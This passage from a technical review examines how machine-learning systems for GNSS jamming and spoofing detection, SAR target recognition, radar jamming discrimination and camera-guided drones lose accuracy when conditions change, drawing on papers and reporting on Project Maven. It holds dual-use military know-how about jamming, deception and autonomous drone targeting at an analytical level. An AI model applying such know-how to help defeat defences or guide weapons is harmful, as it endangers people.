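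A network trained and tested on the same highway data was 99.9% accurate, but networks trained on indoor data were ineffective on the highway data. A network trained on all the spectrogram datasets reached about 91% accuracy. The hardware contributed to these differences. In the hall, two antennas recorded the same chirps as visibly different patterns.

The 99.9% accuracy is much less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.87% accurate on the first highway dataset. That dataset has 197,574 snapshots without interference and only 253 with it. The best F2-score, a version of the F1-score that gives more weight to recall, was 0.95, so at least one network found most of the jamming. But the test set has only 55 jammed snapshots, so missing one more would lower recall by almost two percentage points.

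The team also benchmarked 24 domain adaptation methods on the once-a-second data from low-cost sensors, using only two classes, interference and no interference. The target was always the first highway site. The best methods reached about 90% accuracy when adapting from the indoor hall and about 80% when adapting from the Alps.

These numbers show that models can be moved between sites with some success, but they don't measure how useful the results are. Jamming is rare on the highway, so a detector that never raised an alarm could be more than 90% accurate. The paper describes the scores as close to an upper bound, but that bound comes from outlier detectors tested on the indoor and alpine data, so it is not an in-domain reference for the highway. Recall and false-alarm rates at the highway site, before and after adaptation, would show how useful the adapted models are there.

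### A spoofing threshold that did not transfer

A car can check its satellite position against its own motion. If GNSS puts it 12 metres further east than a second ago, but its speed and heading imply it moved 10 metres, the unexplained difference is 2 metres. Noise causes small differences all the time, but a spoofer who slowly shifts the reported position causes differences that persist.

In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) trained five networks on such differences. Each network scores a window of ten readings between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm at 0.5 or above. The researchers then tested the networks, unchanged, on recordings from another location where trees partly blocked the sky.

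| Network | False alarms, original data | False alarms, new location | Missed attacks, original data | Missed attacks, new location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' design | 0.9% | 12.6% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| LSTM | 1.1% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.18% |
| GRU | 1.0% | 13.1% | 5.9% | 0.06% |
| TCN | 1.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Transformer | 1.0% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 0.12% |

All five networks missed fewer attacks at the new location but raised about ten times as many false alarms. If a network makes one decision a second, a 10% false-alarm rate means six false alarms a minute, and a driver or pilot would soon ignore them.

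The networks still separated spoofed windows from normal ones. Their ROC-AUC, the chance that a random spoofed window scores higher than a random normal one, stayed above 0.999. So the normal windows scored higher than before, often above 0.5, but almost always below the spoofed ones. Tree cover is a plausible cause of the higher scores, because it makes genuine positions noisier, which increases their difference from the car's own motion.

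The ROC-AUC also implies that, for every network, some threshold would have kept both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at about 2% or lower. If both rates equal e at some threshold, a share e of the normal windows scores above it and a share e of the spoofed windows scores below it. At least e² of all pairs of one normal and one spoofed window are then in the wrong order. The lowest ROC-AUC was 0.99957, which leaves 0.043% of pairs in the wrong order, so e is at most about 2.1%.

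The near-perfect ranking may overstate how well the networks detect spoofing, because the normal and spoofed data at the new location come from separate recording sessions. Any other difference between the sessions, such as the route, could have helped the networks tell the two apart.

#### What recalibration would need

The simplest fix is to drive at the new location without spoofing, record the network's scores, and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed. This requires no attack recordings or retraining. With 1,000 independent normal windows, about 10 would exceed that threshold, give or take three, which is a usable estimate. But consecutive windows share nine of their ten readings, so collecting 1,000 independent windows requires at least 10,000 readings.

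In a contested environment, it is hard to be sure that the calibration data are genuine. If an opponent spoofs gently during calibration, the monitor will learn to treat spoofing as normal. To guard against this, a unit could record at a surveyed point, where it knows its true position, or compare the satellite position with inertial sensors over a short period. It would still need some spoofed examples to check that the higher threshold is safe, because normal recordings can't show how many attacks the monitor misses. A vehicle that moves between open ground and forest may need a separate threshold for each.

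*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes a monitor that calibrates its thresholds automatically. It was developed using only data from Stanford University and then tested on recordings from Jammertest 2024. The receiver and antenna models were the same at both places, so the test covers a change of location but not of hardware.

Choosing the threshold more carefully on the original data is not a reliable substitute. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026), by the same team, describes a different network that required several alarms in a row before confirming an attack. The team chose the threshold and the number of alarms on validation data from the original dataset. At the new location, the false-alarm rate was only 1.3%, but the monitor failed to confirm one of the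 four attacks. On a third recording, the false-alarm rate rose to 12.7%. A conventional detector based on a Kalman filter, which also compares predicted and measured motion, caught both attacks there with no false alarms and a shorter average delay.

### Unfamiliar spoofing attacks

A change in the type of attack can reduce a detector's performance more than a change in location. Researchers often study the effect of new attacks with TEXBAT, a public collection of recorded GPS spoofing attacks from Texas, and OAKBAT, a similar collection from Oak Ridge. The attacks range from simple to sophisticated, so researchers can train a detector on some recordings and test it on others.

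*Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Marata, Sankari and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier results, including those of a deep-learning detector that was more than 99% accurate when its training and test recordings were similar. The detector's accuracy was 44% on DS7, a sophisticated TEXBAT attack that was not in its training data, and the review gives a general range of 62% to 78% for its tests across recordings. In an earlier study by the same team, accuracy across recordings ranged from 52% to 99.9%. Detectors trained on complex attacks did better on new attacks than detectors trained on simple ones, which suggests that developers should collect recordings of complex attacks first.

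The team's newer detector combines spectrograms of the raw signal with measurements taken after correlation. They trained it by meta-learning, which prepares a network to adapt from a few labelled examples. After training on two simple attacks, it exceeded 99% accuracy on the other recordings, including DS7, though the paper's abstract gives a lower figure of 95%.

This is a large improvement, but the comparison with the older detectors is uneven because the new one adapts to labelled examples of the attack it is tested on. The researchers also cut each minute of signal into 4-millisecond pieces, so the adaptation and test examples can come from almost the same moment. In the field, someone would have to recognize a new attack by other means and label a sample of it before the detector could adapt.

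Varied training data can improve a detector even if it includes no examples of the exact target conditions. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026), a benchmark of genuine and false satellite signals, kept the spoofing hardware and the number of training samples fixed and varied only the scenarios. Detectors trained on one or two scenarios were nearly perfect in matching conditions but much worse outdoors and where obstacles blocked the direct path. Adding scenarios improved them more reliably than changing their signal processing. This is clearer evidence for the value of varied data than the 5G jamming study, which also changed the amount of data.

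A detector can keep working when conditions change. *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* describes a detector trained on one smartphone model and tested on others, along different driving routes. The detector performed about as well as it did when only the route was new.

### From civilian to military receivers

Most of these data come from civilian receivers, cars and phones, and from jammers or spoofers that testers operated. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which an opponent cannot forge but can jam or replay. Many also use antenna arrays to filter out jamming, so the monitor behind the array receives samples that differ from those in civilian datasets. A threshold or network tuned on civilian recordings would need new tests on military receivers.

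Attacks in tests also differ from those in war. Jammertest publishes its transmission plan, and its jammers follow a schedule regardless of what the receivers do. Zelinka and colleagues point to massive jamming and spoofing in Ukraine, the Baltic countries and Poland, but none of the tests described here uses recordings from those places. An air force would have to measure its monitor's false-alarm rate there to know it.

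## Recognising targets in radar images

Radar can image the ground at night and through cloud, which makes it useful for finding military vehicles. Automatic target recognition software then tries to identify each vehicle. Its developers have little wartime data, and for many years their most popular benchmark made the software look better than it was.

### How a radar builds an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image from echoes that it collects while flying past a scene. The radar sends a pulse, and the delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The radar can separate two objects if their distances differ by about c / 2B or more, where c is the speed of light and B is the pulse's bandwidth. A bandwidth of 500 MHz gives a resolution of 0.3 metres.

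Separating objects at the same distance is harder. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a 1-metre antenna has a beam about 300 metres wide at a distance of 10 km. But as the radar flies, its distance to each point on the ground changes in a slightly different way, so each point's echoes have a distinct sequence of phases. For each pixel, a computer calculates the sequence that a reflector there would produce, removes those phase differences from the recorded echoes and adds the echoes together. Echoes from that point reinforce each other, and the others mostly cancel. Combining echoes from 500 metres of flight gives a resolution of about 0.3 metres at 10 km. The calculation requires a flight path accurate to within a fraction of a wavelength, so navigation errors can blur the image.

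A vehicle looks very different in a SAR image than in a photograph. Plates and corners that reflect the pulse back to the radar appear as bright points, and the vehicle casts a shadow where it blocks the pulse. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even small changes in viewing angle can change which parts reflect most strongly. The shadow's length also depends on the depression angle, which is the angle of the radar beam below horizontal. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a 9.3-metre shadow at 15° and a 2.5-metre shadow at 45°.

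*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons why images of the same vehicle differ. Its crew can turn the turret, open doors or remove fuel tanks. Radar waves also bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so the ground's roughness affects the vehicle's own appearance. Radars also differ in frequency, bandwidth and noise.

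An opponent can cause some of these changes without jamming. If air defences force a radar aircraft flying at 10 km to operate 39 km from its target instead of 20 km, its depression angle falls from 30° to 15°.

### MSTAR and the background problem

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released the MSTAR dataset in the late 1990s. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes it as a key academic benchmark for three decades. In its standard test, networks train on 3,671 images of ten military vehicles taken at a depression angle of 17° and classify 3,203 images taken at 15°. The two-degree difference lengthens the shadow of a vehicle 2.5 metres tall by only about a metre. The harder tests in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) use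 angles of 30° and 45°, or versions of the BMP2 and T72 armoured vehicles that differ from those in the training images.

Modern networks score about 99% on the standard test, but some of that score may come from recognizing the ground around the vehicles. If each type of vehicle is surrounded by the same recognizable patch of ground in the training and test images, a network can do well by learning the patches.

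Researchers have warned about the shared backgrounds in MSTAR images since 2004. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured their effect by blanking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, which removed the vehicle. A network trained and tested on the remaining border was still 73.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. The vehicle alone is also enough for a high score, since a network that saw only the central 64 × 64 pixels was 98.5% accurate. The standard test therefore can't show whether a network is using the vehicle or the background.

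The newer ATRNet-STAR dataset has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on its two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones:

| Input | Accuracy in training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes by eight percentage points, so the background had caused some of the network's errors. But even with the background removed, accuracy still fell by 64 points in new scenes, so most of the loss has another cause. The ground that remained visible may have contributed, since the square was 80 pixels wide and the median box around a vehicle was only 45. Reflections between the vehicle and new ground may also have played a part.

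Lost information can't explain most of the fall in accuracy. Another network, trained on a random sample from all the scenes, was 90.8% accurate. Cluttered scenes supply about 80% of the images, so even if this network made no errors elsewhere, it must have classified at least 88% of the cluttered images correctly. These figures are somewhat too high for a fair comparison because they come from a random split.

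Pretraining on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, scored 99.1% on MSTAR, the same as Shaya's network, which was pretrained on photographs. With the vehicle removed from the images, SARATR-X still scored 79.2%, about six points more than Shaya's network. In new ATRNet-STAR scenes, it scored only 16.8%. Shaya suggests that pretraining may have taught SARATR-X to recognise terrain texture, but has not tested this.

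### Gaps in the viewing angles

Models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the angle, vehicle configuration or sensor changes, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. Shaya measured the effect of depression angle on ATRNet-STAR, using 230 images per vehicle type in every training set. These are the accuracies of networks trained at one angle, with validation scores where the training and test angles match:

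| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Accuracy depends mainly on how far the test angle is from the nearest training angle. Shaya suggests that shadows, strong reflectors and layover (the displacement of tall parts towards the radar) change fastest at steep angles, which would explain the poor scores at 60°. Geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows. The top of a 2.5-metre vehicle shifts by a further 1.8 metres between 45° and 60°, compared with 0.8 metres between 15° and 30°. Its shadow shortens by only 1.1 metres over the steeper range, compared with 5 metres over the shallower one.

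Spreading the same number of training images over more angles can help a developer who doesn't know the wartime angle, because it can shrink the largest gap between that angle and the nearest training angle. A network trained at 45° alone averages about 63% over the four angles and falls to 42% at its worst. One trained at 15°, 45° and 60° averages about 72% and scores 68% at 30°, the angle missing from its training, though it scores lower than the first network where that network was strongest. Shaya also concludes that adding angles does not help if the number of images stays the same, which is true when the gap to the nearest training angle stays the same too.

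Training images that cover an angle for only some vehicle types can also make errors worse. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten types at only one, then tested all 40 at the second angle. When the angles were 45° apart, accuracy on the ten types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten types to the other 30, probably because it had learned to associate the test angle with those 30.

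A military image library is likely to be uneven in the same way, with many views of familiar vehicles and few of new enemy ones. The classifier may then label a new enemy vehicle as a familiar one. Shaya recommends sending an image to an analyst if the candidate vehicle's nearest library image was taken at an angle too far from the current one. This is easy to check because the radar's operators know the current angle.

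### Training on simulated images

Simulated images can fill gaps in the library if networks trained on them also work on measured images. The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to study this. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes the dataset as containing about 1,300 pairs of simulated and measured images of ten vehicle types.

Earlier researchers reached almost 95% accuracy on SAMPLE's measured images after training only on simulated ones, but the dataset makes the task unusually easy. It covers only 70° of the full circle around each vehicle, and its creators used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to build the simulated ones. They also shifted the measured images to line up with the simulated ones, which *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls unrealistic because it requires each measured image to have a simulated match.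 Camus and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

Their own experiment is closer to what a military developer could do with an unfamiliar vehicle. They took one 3D model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet and did not adjust it to match the real vehicle. Their simulator, Salsa, produced 21,600 images from all directions in about seven minutes. During training, they randomly varied the background, noise, resolution and vehicle position. The networks were about 86% accurate on MSTAR's measured images, including images of vehicle versions that the 3D models did not represent.

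Accuracy depended heavily on the simulated ground. It was 77.9% when the simulator left out reflections between vehicle and ground, 79.4% with flat ground, and between 82.3% and 86.4% with nine kinds of rough ground. Networks trained on a random mixture of the nine averaged 86.5%, so developers could match the best result without knowing which ground to simulate. Scholl similarly found in the shortwave experiment that varying the simulated conditions mattered more than making them exact.

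MSTAR's vehicles apparently all stood in the same field, so its images can't be used to test whether the mixture works on different ground. Camus and colleagues tested this with more simulated images. Networks trained on one kind of ground lost 3.7 points on average when the ground changed, and the mixture avoided most of that loss. The French defence ministry and its innovation agency funded the work.

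Networks trained on measured MSTAR images score about 12 points higher than the 86% reached with simulated training images, but they can use the real backgrounds as clues. The simulated images have random backgrounds, which remove those clues, so the 86% is better evidence that a network recognizes vehicles, although the test images contain no jamming.

### How jamming changes a radar image

Noise jamming mainly causes the software to miss or misclassify vehicles, because it covers part of the image with bright interference that can hide them. Deceptive jamming sends back altered copies of the radar's own pulses, which create false objects in the image and cause the software to report vehicles that are not there.

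A jammer has an advantage at long range because its signal travels only one way. When the distance between radar and target doubles, the echo becomes 16 times weaker, but the signal from a jammer beside the target becomes only four times weaker. Image formation counteracts some noise jamming, because noise does not add up over the radar's flight as echoes do. A jammer's copies of the radar's pulses can add up like real echoes, so deception needs less power than noise jamming.

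*Suppression of Deceptive Jamming in SAR Using Amplitude-Dithered Signals* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that many defences vary the radar's signal and rely on the jammer being unable to analyse a pulse in time to copy it. The paper warns that newer jammers may be fast enough.

*Detection-Oriented Evaluation of SAR Dexterous Barrage Jamming Effectiveness* (2025) reports that Russian noise jamming produced bright flares in Sentinel-1 satellite images near the port of Sevastopol. The study also added simulated flares to real airborne radar images of two scenes, one with 13 vehicles and one with nine. As the flares got stronger, a conventional detector that looks for unusually bright pixels stopped detecting the vehicles. This failure was not distribution shift, because the detector uses no trained model.

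### Recognition under jamming

Much of the recent work on recognition under jamming uses range profiles, which plot echo strength against distance along the radar's line of sight. They contain less detail than SAR images but take less time to collect.

*Robust Radar HRRP Recognition under Non-uniform Jamming* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated range profiles of six aircraft and added noise jamming to eight of the radar's 16 frequency bands. When the jamming was 50 dB (100,000 times) stronger than the echo, ordinary networks were 16.7% accurate, the same as guessing, even though the other eight bands were clean and still held information about the aircraft.

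A conventional Wiener filter can recover much of the signal. It multiplies each frequency by

H = P_s / (P_s + P_j)

where P_s and P_j are the signal and jamming power at that frequency. H is close to 1 in a clean band and close to 0 in a heavily jammed one. With this filter, one network was 78.3% accurate. With a filter that learned its weights during training, it was 85.3% accurate. A conventional filter tries to restore the signal, and may discard weak details that distinguish one aircraft from another. The researchers split the data at random and did not hold out a type of jamming, so the results show the benefit of filtering under familiar jamming.

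Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested recognition networks on unfamiliar jammer settings in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*. Their simulated jammer repeatedly records part of a radar pulse and sends it back. They added its signals to simulated echoes from six military aircraft and to measured echoes from five types of airliner. They trained the networks on 15 settings, including one without jamming, and held out six others.

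Before recognition, software removes the most heavily jammed parts of the signal, leaving gaps that produce false copies of the aircraft in the range profile. Sun and colleagues calculate how a single reflecting point would look after the same removal, and give the result to their network as a guide to the distortion. They also use a training method that groups examples of the same aircraft.

| Network | Simulated echoes, familiar settings | Simulated echoes, new settings | Measured echoes, familiar settings | Measured echoes, new settings |
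|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five existing designs | 91.9% | 68.7% | 92.9% | 77.3% |
| New design without the two additions | 96.4% | 76.4% | 96.4% | 81.9% |
| Full new design | 97.2% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 89.0% |

The two additions raised accuracy by less than one point under familiar settings and by seven to eight points under new ones, so a test with only familiar settings would have missed most of their benefit. The new settings used the same type of jammer and the same range of values as the familiar ones, and a new type of jammer could cause a larger loss of accuracy. Without a network trained on the six new settings for comparison, it is also unclear how much of the remaining loss better training could recover.

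Removing jamming before recognition creates another distribution shift if the classifier trained only on clean signals. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, warn that removal can delete real parts of a target or leave false ones. Their network instead identifies the aircraft and the jamming together. They simulated four types of jamming in all 15 possible combinations and used the same four types for training and testing.

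### Telling false objects from real ones

Three further studies look for jamming in SAR images. In *Lightweight Discrimination Network for Non-spoofing Active Jamming in SAR under Low JSR*, Wang, Pu and colleagues trained a network to identify 19 types of simulated jamming or report that there was none. It was 99.6% accurate, compared with 90.8% to 98.1% for six other networks. Knowing the type of jamming could help an operator choose how to remove it, but the network was tested only on types it had been trained on.

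Pu, Wu and colleagues, in *A Scattering Feature-Enhanced Network for SAR Deceptive Jamming Discrimination*, tried to separate real objects from simulated false ones. One clue is that a jammer transmits from a fixed place, so its false objects produce a different pattern of echoes over the radar's flight. Their network averaged 95.0% accuracy over seven noise levels, compared with 82.9% for a standard network, ResNet-50. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −15 dB, the scores were 91.0% and 68.8%. Adding their input-processing step to ResNet-50 raised its average to 90.7%, so the choice of input explains much of the improvement. The published results do not include a separate test on an unseen jammer.

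In *MFE-STN*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on four of their six simulated classes and held out the other two. Their processing step raised the average F1-score on the four training classes by 12.19% and also improved identification of the two held-out classes. Holding out classes is a better test of unfamiliar deception, although all six came from the same simulation.

### Tests with real interference

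Simulated jamming usually leaves out receiver saturation. *Precise Representation Model of SAR Saturated Interference* (2025) explains that saturation creates new interference components that existing removal methods do not model accurately. A removal method that works in simulation may therefore fail on a saturated receiver.

*RFI Removal from SAR Imagery via Sparse Parametric Estimation of LFM Interferences* (2025) includes a test on real interference in a Sentinel-1 image of the Yemeni coast. The method made the image visibly cleaner, but this is only indirect evidence about recognition, because removing interference may damage details that a classifier relies on.

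*Experimental Characterization of a Multifunction X-Band AESA Radar Demonstrator* (2026) reports a test with a physical high-power jammer and a cooperating ship. The radar combined signals from several antenna channels to suppress the jammer, after which the ship became visible. The researchers compared the radar's estimate of the ship's direction with the position the ship broadcast. The test covered detection, which can succeed with much less detail than a classifier needs to identify the ship.

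## Drones that steer by camera when signals are jammed

Most small attack drones use a camera instead of radar to look for targets. Jamming does not stop the camera from working, so onboard software can keep steering by its images after the drone loses its radio link or satellite positioning. An analyst from a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, interviewed in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), said that Russian jammers can cover almost the whole spectrum, but shortages of power and people keep them from running all day. Their operators usually work out who is flying before they switch the jammers on, so a link can work for the first ten minutes of a flight and then fail.

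Besides using camera guidance, crews counter jamming by fitting drones with two or three receivers on separate frequencies, or by controlling them through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

### Tracking, motion and maps

The simplest use of the camera is to follow a target that a person has already chosen. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose drone can steer itself over the last 500 metres. The pilot flew by hand, selected an old car on a dirt road, and let go of the control stick after the software locked on. The drone then flew to the car. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports more generally that pilots still fly the drones, while neural networks recognize objects and steer the last stretch.

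Tracking software typically stores the target's appearance at lock-on, searches each new frame for the best match, and turns the drone to keep that match at the right point in the image. Because it reads the camera directly, it avoids any degradation of the video sent to the pilot. But the pilot needs a working link until lock-on, and a cheap camera limits how early the software can lock on. With a 90-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres at a distance of 500 metres, so a 6-metre vehicle is only about four pixels long. At 100 metres it is about 19 pixels long.

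A drone that has lost satellite navigation also needs to know how far it has moved. Visual odometry estimates this from the shift of the ground between frames. For a camera pointing straight down,

distance moved = height above ground × shift in pixels / focal length in pixels

The camera in the example has a focal length of 320 pixels. At a height of 200 metres, a shift of 16 pixels in the image means the drone has moved 10 metres. If the ground has dropped by 20 metres but the software still uses a height of 200 metres, it will calculate 10 metres when the drone has moved 11.

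Small errors like this add up over a flight. For example, an error of 2% of the distance travelled comes to 400 metres after 20 km. From a height of 200 metres, the example camera covers only 200 metres to each side, so the target would be well outside the picture. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, also drift.

Matching camera images of the ground to a stored map can correct the drift, because each good match gives a position that does not depend on the previous one. *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (2025) divides this into three steps: finding the part of the map most like the camera image, matching individual points between the two, and calculating the camera's position from those points.

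*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) tested this kind of correction in real flights, using a stored map of heights instead of photographs. In one flight, the researchers gave the system a starting position that was 32 metres wrong, and it corrected the error by the end. The system worked better in built-up areas, which had more distinctive objects. Every flight of more than 1 km ended because of the battery, not because the drone was lost, so the flights are weak evidence about drift over tens of kilometres.

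### Snow, smoke and other changes in the picture

A drone that steers by camera relies on images instead of radio signals. Jamming therefore affects it less, but the weather, the season and the state of the ground affect it more. Some changes in these conditions cause distribution shift, while others remove information that any model would need.

Darkness, thick smoke and low cloud mostly remove information from the camera image. An infrared camera can restore some of it at night, but heat images differ from the daylight images used to train many networks and from the daylight maps that some software must match them to. Training on infrared images does not fully solve this problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds substantial shifts both within and between infrared drone datasets, which differ in weather, altitude, viewpoint and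 sensor.

Snow and bare trees change how the terrain looks but leave more of the information in place, so they are closer to pure distribution shift. Shelling changes the ground itself, so a map made before the battle may no longer match the camera image. A drone can still estimate its motion over a ruined village, because that only requires comparing one frame with the next.

Decoys are the visual equivalent of spoofing. At a range where a tank covers four pixels, an inflatable copy may produce the same image, in which case no amount of training would enable a network to tell them apart. At closer range, the copy may have visible differences that a network could learn if its training images included decoys.

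Map matching is harder at low altitude because maps show the ground as if from directly above. Software can treat the ground as flat when a drone is high up, but tall objects appear displaced when the camera is low and looks out at an angle. A roof 15 metres above the ground, seen at 45 degrees, appears 15 metres from its place on the map. *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* reports that the flat-ground assumption fails below about 300 metres when cameras look out at an angle. Height data can correct the displacement, but *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026) states that readily available global height maps are often much coarser than the photographs, and that poor or missing height data noticeably reduce accuracy at low altitude. The paper proposes a method that doesn't need height maps. Jamming can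 expose drones to this problem if crews respond by flying low to put hills between the drones and the jammer.

The camera can also fail physically. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on US military AI, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that ocean spray on the lenses of small drone boats sometimes stopped the software from tracking a ship. Retraining the software cannot restore a view blocked by water, but a second lens might keep the ship in view.

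### Measured losses across seasons and regions

In *VISTA*, Shafferman, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested map matching on aerial images from different seasons and, in a large indoor hall, from different camera angles. They note that earlier learned methods, which match small details such as corners and edges, get worse as the change in appearance becomes more extreme. Their own system matches the layout of objects. It outlines objects in the video, tracks them from frame to frame, calculates each one's position, and then searches for the same arrangement in another map.

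Suppose a barn and a pond are 70 metres apart in the summer map. If two objects in the winter map are also 70 metres apart, they could be the same barn and pond, whatever their colour. The software gives each such comparison a weight of

exp(−x² / 2σ²)

where x is the difference between the two distances and σ is the expected error. With σ at 2 metres, a difference of 1 metre gets a weight of 0.88 and a difference of 4 metres gets 0.14. Differences above a set limit get no weight at all. The software then searches for the largest group of objects whose distances all agree.

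Recall was up to 69% higher than with the older methods, and the system needed no training on the test sites. The 69% figure is the best case across the seasonal and camera-angle tests, so it doesn't measure how much snow reduces recall. The method depends on the drone's own estimate of its motion to place the objects, so drift will distort the layout, and shelling can remove some of the objects.

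A test of seasonal change needs a same-season result for comparison. *One year in a forest* (2026) is well designed for this. The researchers made maps in June, October and January, then tested five methods on runs from August, November and March without updating the maps. Each map has a run from its own season as a reference for the other runs. The study used a ground vehicle that kept to a corridor 10 metres wide, whereas a drone sees the same place from many heights and angles.

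*Towards Lifelong Aerial Autonomy* (2026) reserves whole flights for testing instead of random images, setting aside 11 of its benchmark's 21 drone missions. Of the 2,748 test images, 602 are infrared. The benchmark includes changes of season and scale, but all the missions took place in two districts of the Chinese city of Qingdao, so it does not test how well a system would handle a move between theatres of war.

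For vehicle recognition, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to such a move in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. The team, which includes US Army Research Laboratory researchers, used aerial images from New Zealand, Utah and an existing public dataset. They scored detectors by AP50, which counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half and averages precision over different levels of recall.

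Adapting a detector to the new region raised AP50 by 4 to 23% over training on the old region alone. Adapted and unadapted detectors were tested on the same images, so those images must have contained useful information that the unadapted detectors missed. Distribution shift therefore probably caused at least part of the loss in accuracy, although the adaptation also added synthetic training images, which might have helped even without a change of region.

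Even the larger gain probably understates what a drone would face. Fang and colleagues used images that all had the same resolution, 12.5 cm per pixel, so a 4.5-metre car is 36 pixels long. From twice the height, the same camera would show it as 18 pixels long. The cars were also civilian, and nobody was trying to hide them.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests publicly available detectors on new military recordings that include small and partly hidden objects. It tests the detectors both as supplied and after further training on civilian drone images. The study merges cars, buses, trucks and tanks into a single vehicle class. This allows comparison of models that have no class for tanks, but a good score would not show that a detector can tell a tank from a bus.

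### Project Maven's figures

The best-known figures for how much accuracy a system loses when it moves between theatres come from journalists' reporting on Project Maven. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video and grew into a system that combines many kinds of imagery and suggests targets to staff. It does not steer small drones, but its networks have to recognize the same vehicles from above as those drones do.

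News reports often repeat that Maven's accuracy falls to 30% in snow. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) attributes the figure to Bloomberg, though the article is mainly about a *New York Times* report. On 29 February 2024, OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* reproduced the opening of what appears to be the Bloomberg story. The tests must be older than that, so the figure is a poor guide to the versions in use in late 2026.

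Manson gave more figures in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, adds a baseline from Afghanistan.

| Condition | Reported success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Tanks, various kinds of imagery | About 60% | York |
| The same task, done by soldiers | 84% | York |
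| Tanks in snow | 30% | York |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |

Manson also wrote a magazine story about Maven for Bloomberg, so most or all of the figures probably come from her reporting, and the accounts do not independently confirm one another. None of them gives the number of images or defines accuracy, so the figures could describe recall, precision or another measure.

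Manson's account supports distribution shift as the main cause. In the Philippines, the objects were different and the background was largely green instead of desert. In Ukraine, the networks failed to recognize objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The US then collected new satellite images, including pictures of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and contractors retrained the networks. Scores began to recover, which retraining could not have achieved if snow had simply hidden the tanks. Manson does not say how much or how quickly they recovered.

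York gives the soldiers' score only for the general task, so it is unknown how much of the loss retraining could recover. If soldiers also did much worse in snow, the images probably contained less information, but if they still identified 80% of tanks, nearly all of Maven's loss would be avoidable.

Maven's earliest networks had trouble even in Somalia, one of their first intended locations. According to Manson's interview with Hendrix, they processed each video frame separately, so the marker around an object flickered on and off. They also marked far too many things, and analysts soon stopped using them. These were faults in the model and its design, not evidence of distribution shift between theatres.

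### The Alaska drone trial

Two of the companies in the June 2025 Alaska trial, AeroVironment and a startup called Dragoon, brought long-range attack drones designed to find and hit targets without GPS or a working radio link.

Stockman reports in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* that an AeroVironment drone hit a target with the help of GPS, but drones of that type never hit one when GPS was blocked. One flew into a mountain after its navigation was blocked, narrowly missing the soldiers who were operating the jammers. Loss of GPS probably triggered the failures, but these results don't show whether a vision model failed, the software around it had a bug, or the camera did not capture enough.

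AeroVironment's drone also failed to launch at first. Dragoon's had engine trouble, which was a hardware fault, and later had navigation problems. Stockman gives no cause for the failed launch or the navigation problems.

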